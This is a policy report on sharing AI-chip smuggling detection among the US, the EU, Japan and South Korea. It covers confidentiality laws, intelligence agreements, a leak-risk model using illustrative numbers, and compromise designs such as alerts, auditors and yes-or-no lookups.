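In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars BIS from publicly disclosing licence applications, the results of end-use checks and evidence from investigations unless the Commerce Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest. The rule covers only public disclosure, so it does not stop BIS from showing a file to an ally in confidence, but it gives the ally no right to ask for one. The law on trade statistics separately protects export filings, also with a national-interest exception.

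EU law limits how authorities share information about catch-all cases. The dual-use regulation requires them to protect personal data, commercially sensitive information and national security, and it applies the confidentiality rules of a 1997 regulation on customs cooperation. Under the 1997 regulation, an authority can send information to a country outside the EU if that country has legally committed to assist in return. If the information came from another member state, that state may have to agree first. For example, Germany's BAFA could not simply forward a Dutch refusal to Japan's METI.

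Data protection is a smaller obstacle to sharing than business secrecy. The EU's data protection rules cover information about people, such as the name and passport number of a shell company's director, but not a chip's serial number. The Commission has recognised South Korea's protection of personal data as adequate, including in public bodies. Its 2019 decision on Japan covered only businesses, so sending a director's details to METI needs another legal basis, such as an important public interest. Licence files can also reveal a company's customers, prices and plans, and a European exporter may fear that a foreign ministry will pass them to a competitor.

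Japan has two relevant secrecy laws. The first, in force since 2014, covers defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counterterrorism, and punishes leaks with up to ten years in prison. The second, in force since May 2025, covers sensitive information about essential infrastructure and the supply chains of critical goods, and punishes leaks with up to five years in prison. It also introduced security clearances for people in private companies who handle this information. Before then, officials had no comparable way to show a chipmaker's staff a secret warning about its supply chain unless the older law covered it.

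The 2025 law was partly meant to reassure allies, and it lets ministries share protected information with governments that guard it equally well. Its scope depends on what the ministries designate. An assessment of how China obtains Japanese chipmaking technology could be designated, but the record of one suspicious server sale would probably remain under officials' ordinary duty of confidentiality.

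Japanese customs law lets officers give information to a foreign customs service that offers the same in return and keeps it secret, but the recipient may not use it as evidence in a criminal trial. A German prosecutor who wanted Japanese shipping records for a smuggling case would have to make a separate request for legal assistance. The EU and Japan have had an agreement on such requests since 2011.

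South Korea's Foreign Trade Act bars officials who administer export controls from disclosing a company's business secrets without its consent. Separate rules cover military secrets and national core technologies. If the trade ministry wanted to tell BAFA about a suspicious order for SK Hynix memory, it could probably share the buyer's name more easily than the price or technical specifications. The ministry could ask SK Hynix for consent. The company has its own reasons to report a suspicious buyer, but it may not want foreign officials to study its sales.

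### Agreements on classified information

Governments usually need a formal agreement before they exchange classified documents. The agreement sets out how the recipient must store the documents and who may read them, but it does not oblige any government to send them.

| Parties | Agreement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Japan | None in force by mid-2025; the two were working towards one | – |
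| EU and South Korea | None in force by mid-2025 | – |
| Japan and South Korea | Signed in November 2016 | Classified military information |
| US and EU | Signed in 2007 | Classified information in general |
| US and Japan | Signed in 2007 | Classified military information |
| US and South Korea | Signed in 1987 | Classified military information |

Some EU members have their own agreements. By 2021 Japan had them with France, Italy and Germany, but not with the Netherlands, the EU country whose chipmaking machines matter most. National agreements partly fit how the EU divides responsibilities, because national authorities decide on licences and national agencies hold most of the intelligence.

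The pact between Japan and South Korea was written with North Korea's missiles in mind. It could cover, for example, a defence ministry's secret report that a Chinese military institute was buying H200s through Osaka. It would not normally cover a METI licence file or a Korean customs record, which are confidential but not military secrets. The pact has also been fragile. In August 2019, South Korea announced that it would end the pact in response to Japan's export restrictions. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the pact would have lapsed, and fully restored the agreement in March 2023.

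These agreements generally forbid the recipient to pass a document to a third country without the supplying government's consent. If the United States gives Japan a classified report about a broker who works in both Osaka and Busan, Japan needs American permission to show it to South Korea. The United States has agreements with the EU, Japan and South Korea and has the most intelligence to offer, so it can decide which of them learns what. A 2014 arrangement made this role explicit for intelligence on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes by letting Japan and South Korea exchange classified information through the Pentagon.

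Much of the evidence about diverted chips is unclassified. Germany's BAFA can give Japan's METI a buyer's name, a false address or a list of serial numbers in confidence without a treaty on military secrets, if German law allows it and any other government that supplied the information agrees.

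## Should one jurisdiction's detection capability be shared or kept out of other regimes?

A government that can detect diverted AI chips may decide not to share that capability with its partners, and those partners may separately decide not to allow its use on their own territory. For example, American agencies would probably welcome location software in every data centre in Osaka, but Japan might not. The same agencies would be very unlikely to tell Japan which informant exposed a broker, though Japan might like to know.

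The United States usually holds the detection capability, because American agencies and companies have most of the technical means. But Japan's trade ministry, METI, or Germany's licensing authority, BAFA, may have the only record of a particular shipment, so they also have to decide what to share. Governments seldom publish their reasons for sharing or withholding, so several of the arguments below are reconstructions from laws, past cases and how the detection methods work.

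### What a government can share

Suppose the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns that a trader in Osaka is about to send 40 servers containing Nvidia H200s to a shell company in Malaysia. BIS could share its detection capability with Japan's trade ministry (METI) in five forms.

| Form | In this case | What a leak would tell smugglers |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A warning that this shipment may contain H200s | That someone noticed this shipment |
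| Data | Serial numbers, invoices and the buyer's other orders | Which records the holder has |
| Method | The signs that made an analyst pick out this trader | What to avoid in every later shipment |
| Tool | Software or reference servers that METI can run itself | How to test a scheme before trying it |
| Function built into the chip | Chips that answer location checks wherever they run | Little, unless the chips' secret keys leak too |

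Leaking a detection method can do more damage than leaking an alert, because it can compromise every later case that depends on the method rather than just one. Theft of chips' private keys would be worse still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the private key as the main security problem for location checks, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location.

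Sharing the detection tool, and not only its alerts, also makes the partner more independent. If METI has the tool, it can look for diverted chips that BIS has overlooked, instead of only deciding whether to believe BIS's alerts.

### The case for sharing

Smugglers choose their routes, so a detection method that only one country uses will push some smuggling into other countries. Ansari makes this argument about cloud computing, where a customer turned away by one provider can go to another in a less regulated country. Applying it to smuggled chips is this report's inference, but it fits the spread of American controls from China to South-East Asia. If checks in South-East Asia become stricter, brokers have more reason to try routing chips through Osaka or Frankfurt.

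The governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration, which include Japan and South Korea but no EU member, affirmed that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", according to Times of Oman. That sentence does not commit them to passing on any data.

Detection is also of little use to a government that cannot act on it. BIS would need Japanese customs officers to seize a crate of chips in Osaka, for example. Avellar and Grunewald accept that tracking chips may be impractical once a foreign company owns them, unless the governments have a formal way to cooperate. Investigators would need the company's records and perhaps inspections abroad. A registry of chip owners would also miss many resales between foreign countries unless the governments there helped.

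Malaysia said in November 2026 that it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The servers in Singapore's 2025 criminal case had gone on to Malaysia, so neither country could have traced the whole route alone.

Another argument for sharing, also a reconstruction, is that partners can correct the holder's mistakes. According to the indictment that Avellar and Grunewald cite, one defendant in the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. An official who knew the local firms would have been more likely to notice. Local officials may also know that a company with an odd name and no website is a real university supplier.

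If BIS wrongly named an honest operator in Busan as a smuggler, the operator could lose its lenders. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled as the sector waited for possible American controls, although that was a reaction to policy rather than to a false alert.

### The case for withholding

American law keeps licence files and evidence from investigations from the public, but it does not show which methods officials withhold from allies or why. The arguments for withholding them are therefore mostly reconstructions of what officials might be thinking.

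The most obvious reason for secrecy is that smugglers adapt. Resellers in China already search shipments for hidden trackers, and a leaked list of warning signs would let a broker place an order that shows none of them. But secrecy is more useful for some methods than others. Avellar and Grunewald openly describe the main ways to defeat location checks based on signal delay, so BIS would gain nothing by hiding the principle from METI. It would gain more by hiding which serial numbers inspectors will ask for next, or which combination of signs triggers an investigation.

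Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even when everything except the key is public. Using signal delay to check a chip's location comes fairly close to this, since a smuggler who knows how the check works still can't make a signal travel faster than light. A rule for spotting suspicious orders is much easier to evade once smugglers know it. This suggests sharing delay-based checks freely and guarding the screening rules.

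An alert can expose a human source even if it reveals nothing about methods. If only three people knew that an Osaka trader had relabelled a shipment of servers, the trader would infer from a customs search that one of them had talked. BIS might let the shipment leave to protect an informant who could expose ten more shipments. METI would never learn of that decision and might later conclude that the US had not detected the shipment.

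Trade data also has commercial value, and a partner might let it reach an exporter's competitors. The San Francisco signatories recognised a broader form of this risk in their declaration, which, according to Times of Oman, lists the unauthorised exposure of data passing through ports and logistics systems among the events that could cause significant harm.

Finally, a partner may not act on what it receives, as happened in Japan for about a year in the Toshiba Machine case. But the jurisdiction that holds the capability can also be slow. Commerce Department investigators began examining the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024, and the department blacklisted it only in November 2026. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account in which unnamed officials said that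 Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS.

The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges are public. House Democrats asked the department on 19 November 2026 what influence Nvidia had had on the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), describes the affair as also exposing divisions within the Trump administration. If the allegation is true, it favours sharing detection capability, because a second government with the same evidence could have opened its own case, and a company would have had to influence both governments.

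### Why a partner might refuse

Other governments have most reason to resist detection through a location function in AI chips, because it can be installed without their consent. Under the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Secretary would consult the American secretaries of state, defence and energy before requiring security mechanisms on exported chips. The quoted passage gives no role to the governments of the countries where the chips run.

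One objection is that location checks could enable surveillance. Results for every Nvidia chip in Japan would show an American company where the country's computing capacity is, possibly including capacity in government laboratories. A single check reveals little, and Scher and Thiergart point out that such checks need no physical access and might disclose only a chip's general location, which makes them less intrusive than an inspection. This objection is a reconstruction, and its strength depends on how long the company keeps the results and who can demand them.

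Dependence is another reason to hesitate, though again no government cited here has made this argument about chip detection. If METI relied on Nvidia to locate chips, it could lose that ability when Nvidia changed its software or Washington changed its policy. It would also see only the cases the Americans chose to share, and could be worse off than with no shared information if its officials stopped looking for themselves.

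Ansari writes that concentrating the power to disable chips creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable. He describes proposals for chips that fall to 1% of their normal performance when a digital licence expires, or that stop working if their location cannot be verified. Finding a chip does not require either feature, but updates to its built-in software could add both location checks and shut-off, and a data centre in Munich may be unable to tell what an update contains. Ansari also describes designs with open-source security processors, which outsiders could examine.

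The last objection is that sharing information could draw a government into enforcing another country's rules. Suppose BIS tells German officials that a Frankfurt data centre rents 2,000 H200s to a Chinese company without an American licence. The rental breaks no German export law, so the officials would either do nothing or help enforce a rule Germany never adopted. European leaders have made a similar complaint about the MATCH Act, the American bill on allied chipmaking equipment. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called it "extremely unwise" and "extra-jurisdictional" on 2 December 2026. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said beside him that Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure".

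Chen (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, reported these remarks for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that has a stake in the dispute but took Jetten's words from Reuters. Neither leader was talking about detection, but a government that calls American jurisdiction over Dutch machines illegitimate would find it awkward to let American software be used to police chips in Eindhoven.

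A complete refusal would be hard to carry out. Nvidia already requires newer cloud companies abroad to run its location software as a condition of sale. The EU could forbid its cloud companies to comply, but they would then risk losing chips that have no good substitute. A government has more control over its own officers. It can decline to help with inspections, or make its help depend on what the Americans collect and how they use it.

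### A model of the leak risk

This example uses invented numbers to show how the main considerations fit together. A method catches 60% of diversion wherever authorities use it. The holder's territory accounts for 60% of all diversion, and the partner's for 40%. If the method leaks, smugglers adapt and it catches only 20% everywhere.

If the jurisdiction with the detection method keeps it to itself, it catches 60% of the diversion on its own territory and none on its partner's, so it catches 36% of the total. If it shares the method, the two jurisdictions catch 60% of the total when the method doesn't leak and 20% when it does. If the chance of a leak is *q*, the expected catch with sharing is 60% − 40% × *q*, which is more than 36% as long as *q* is below 60%.

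If only 10% of diversion runs through the partner, the holder catches 54% of all diversion by keeping the method to itself, and sharing is better only if the chance of a leak is below 15%. With these catch rates, sharing is better whenever the chance of a leak is less than one and a half times the partner's share of diversion. Once that share passes two thirds, sharing is better even if a leak is certain, because the holder would catch less than 20% of all diversion by withholding the method.

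The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Catch without sharing | Sharing pays if the chance of a leak is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of diversion runs through the partner | 36% | 60% |
| Only 10% runs through the partner | 54% | 15% |
| Withholding drives smugglers to the partner, whose share rises from 40% to 60% | 24% | 90% |
| The partner acts on only half of what it detects | 36% | 37.5% |
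| The method has a 10% chance of leaking even if the holder keeps it | 33.6% | 66% |

The third row shows why today's routes are a poor guide to whether detection capability should be shared. The decision depends on the share of chip smuggling to China that would run through the EU, Japan or South Korea after smugglers react to stricter checks elsewhere. Today's routes suggest a small share, and so a strong case for withholding, only because no known case has run through any of the three.

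As the fourth row shows, a partner that ignores half of its own findings must be much better at keeping secrets for sharing to be worthwhile.

The risk of a leak also grows with time and with the number of authorities that hold the method. If a shared method has a 10% chance of leaking each year, the chance that it leaks within nine years is about 61%. Sharing would then do better than withholding in the early years and worse later, unless the holder replaced the method. If each of the EU's 27 national authorities has an independent 3% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 56%, compared with about 14% for five authorities.

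The model treats every diverted chip as equally important and counts caught shipments as the only benefit. It leaves out the danger to informants, the harm from false alarms, and the smugglers who give up because they expect to be caught. It also assumes that the holder cares about diversion wherever it happens, which describes the United States fairly well. A Japanese official whose job is to stop breaches of Japanese law would gain less from helping South Korea but would still be harmed by a leak.

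The model depends on the partner's share of diversion, the catch rate and the chance of a leak. Nobody has published these figures, so the model cannot show whether a government should share a particular method. It does help identify what officials disagree about, because an official who wants to withhold a method must believe either that few chips would be diverted through the partner or that the partner is very likely to leak.

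### Alerts without methods

The simplest compromise is for BIS to tell METI about the Osaka shipment without explaining how it knows. Customs officers can open the crates, and if they find H200s that the trader has declared as ordinary servers, the hardware is evidence, so nobody has to produce an informant or describe a detection method in court. This works less well after the chips have left.

Suppose in the model that alerts let the partner stop 30% of the diversion on its territory, half as much as the full method would. Suppose too that alerts carry a 10% chance of exposing the method, and that a leak would cut the share of diversion stopped to 10% on the partner's territory and 20% on the holder's. Sharing alerts would then stop an expected total of about 45% of diversion across both territories, compared with 36% if the holder shared nothing. Sharing the full method would stop more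 than alerts only if its chance of leaking were below 38%.

METI, however, cannot judge an alert it cannot check. It may also count the same evidence twice if BIS and South Korea both send warnings based on one informant. The sender could reduce these problems by stating how confident it is and whether the warning has the same source as an earlier one. METI should in turn report what it found so that BIS can learn from false alarms.

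Alerts also need a limit on subject matter. Extradition treaties commonly require that an act be a crime in both countries, and governments could adopt a similar test here. The test would allow an alert about H200s leaving Osaka without a licence, because Japan and the United States both control that export, but not an alert about a Chinese tenant in an Osaka data centre. This would address much of the objection to enforcing foreign rules, but it would leave rentals to American law alone.

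### Independent auditors

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit private auditors, who could inspect data centres and perhaps consult American export filings through a secure system. Under their proposal, the auditors would answer to the US government. A host government would have less reason to object if it accredited them as well. An auditor in Osaka could then, for example, tell the Japanese and American governments that 3 of 50 sampled chips were missing without disclosing the operator's customer list.

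This design protects business data better than handing files to a foreign ministry. It is weaker at protecting detection methods, because auditors have to know what to look for and can take that knowledge to their next job. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays also has some reason to find nothing. Governments could assign auditors at random and collect the fees themselves, but the whole system would take time to set up.

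Inspections are also an option for a government that rejects foreign software. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Their argument concerns treaties between rivals, but it applies here too. Japan could decline to connect its chips to American servers and have METI or a joint auditor count the chips in person. These inspections would cost more and happen less often than remote checks.

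### Questions that return only yes or no

A jurisdiction could also let partners query its system for specific facts without giving them access to the underlying files. Before licensing a sale, BAFA might check whether another government has refused the same buyer, or whether a server with a given serial number is still where its owner says it is. The EU's lookup tool for British officials already works partly this way.

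Simple lookups are already possible with private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. More ambitious checks are further off. Ansari describes protected areas inside chips that could prove a fact about a computing job, such as its total size, without revealing the data. The version on current Nvidia chips does not yet work across several processors at once, so it could not be used to verify a large training run.

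Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If the system accepted questions about groups of companies, ten questions would be enough to find the one suspect in a list of 1,024, by halving the list each time. The holder would therefore have to limit the number of questions, record them and require a real licence application behind each one. The holder can also learn from a question which company the other side is examining, although cryptography can hide this.

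The answer "no" can also mislead, because it may mean that a buyer is clean or only that nobody has investigated it. A third answer, "no information", would be more accurate in the second case, and officials should not treat it as approval.

### Staged access and reciprocal terms

A jurisdiction with a detection capability that doubts its partner can share alerts first, then data and eventually methods, if the partner acts on what it receives and keeps it secret. It can also vary small details in each partner's copy so that it can trace a leak to its source. However, a partner's good behaviour with minor secrets is only limited evidence that it will protect major ones, because a spy inside its ministry would wait for more valuable information.

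Kim also proposes tiers, but he wants the United States and South Korea to use them to monitor large concentrations of computing power together, with higher limits for allies. He borrows the cybersecurity principle of zero trust, under which a system checks a user's identity and authority at every step and grants only the access the task requires. In a shared database, this would let a Korean official see the file on one buyer without being able to download the rest.

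Such a database would still be subject to data-protection law. Kim notes that Korean and EU rules treat access from abroad as an international transfer, even if the server is in the home country. A portal in Frankfurt that showed METI the name of a shell company's director would therefore need the same legal basis as an email to METI containing the name.

Reciprocal terms address the fear that one side will collect the other's data without sharing its own. BIS could supply location results in exchange for Japanese and Korean export declarations. The agreement could forbid commercial use and onward sharing, set a deadline for acting on alerts, and give companies a way to challenge errors. The State Department's planned cargo platform shows why governments should settle such terms before they connect their systems. Bureaucracy Times says it is unclear who will have access to the data, how companies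 can correct errors and what happens to those that fail to qualify as trusted shippers. The department has also left the choice of technical standard to the applicants.

Remote shut-off calls for stricter terms than sharing information does. Ansari describes proposals that would require several governments to approve before anyone could disable a chip. No prototype exists, and the designers would have to decide what happens when one government does not answer. The EU, Japan and South Korea would find it simpler to accept location checks only on chips built without a shut-off function.

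### What would suit the EU, Japan and South Korea

Unclassified alerts in both directions are the best starting point for the EU, Japan and South Korea. Their control lists now cover current AI chips, so their officers can legally stop an unlicensed H200 at the border. The alerts also require no agreement on classified information.

The EU is also well placed to answer yes-or-no questions. It could offer Japan and South Korea something like its British lookup tool once they met its legal conditions for sharing refusals. Receiving a sensitive detection method would be harder for the EU. BIS could limit the risk by giving the method only to the few national authorities that handle most AI-chip exports, but smugglers could then move the goods to another member state before exporting them.

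Japan is a good candidate for sharing alerts reciprocally, as its customs law requires. The law bans the use of shared information in foreign criminal trials, but this matters less for alerts, which officers need only to decide where to look. Japan's new security clearances could also support staged access to more sensitive material, if ministries designate evidence about diverted chips as protected.

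South Korea protects business secrets, which favours yes-or-no checks on buyers and alerts that leave out prices and technical specifications. KOSTI, the agency that already classifies goods for exporters, might be a credible local auditor, but it would need a clear legal mandate to inspect data centres and report to a foreign government.

Location checks could involve the EU, Japan and South Korea more directly. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to set up the reference servers, and BIS to ask exporters or chip owners for periodic checks. The three could instead ask to run the servers on their own territory and receive the results at the same time as the US. The network would be cheap to run, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. All three would still depend on Nvidia to make its chips respond, but they would no longer have to rely on the US to tell them where the chips were.
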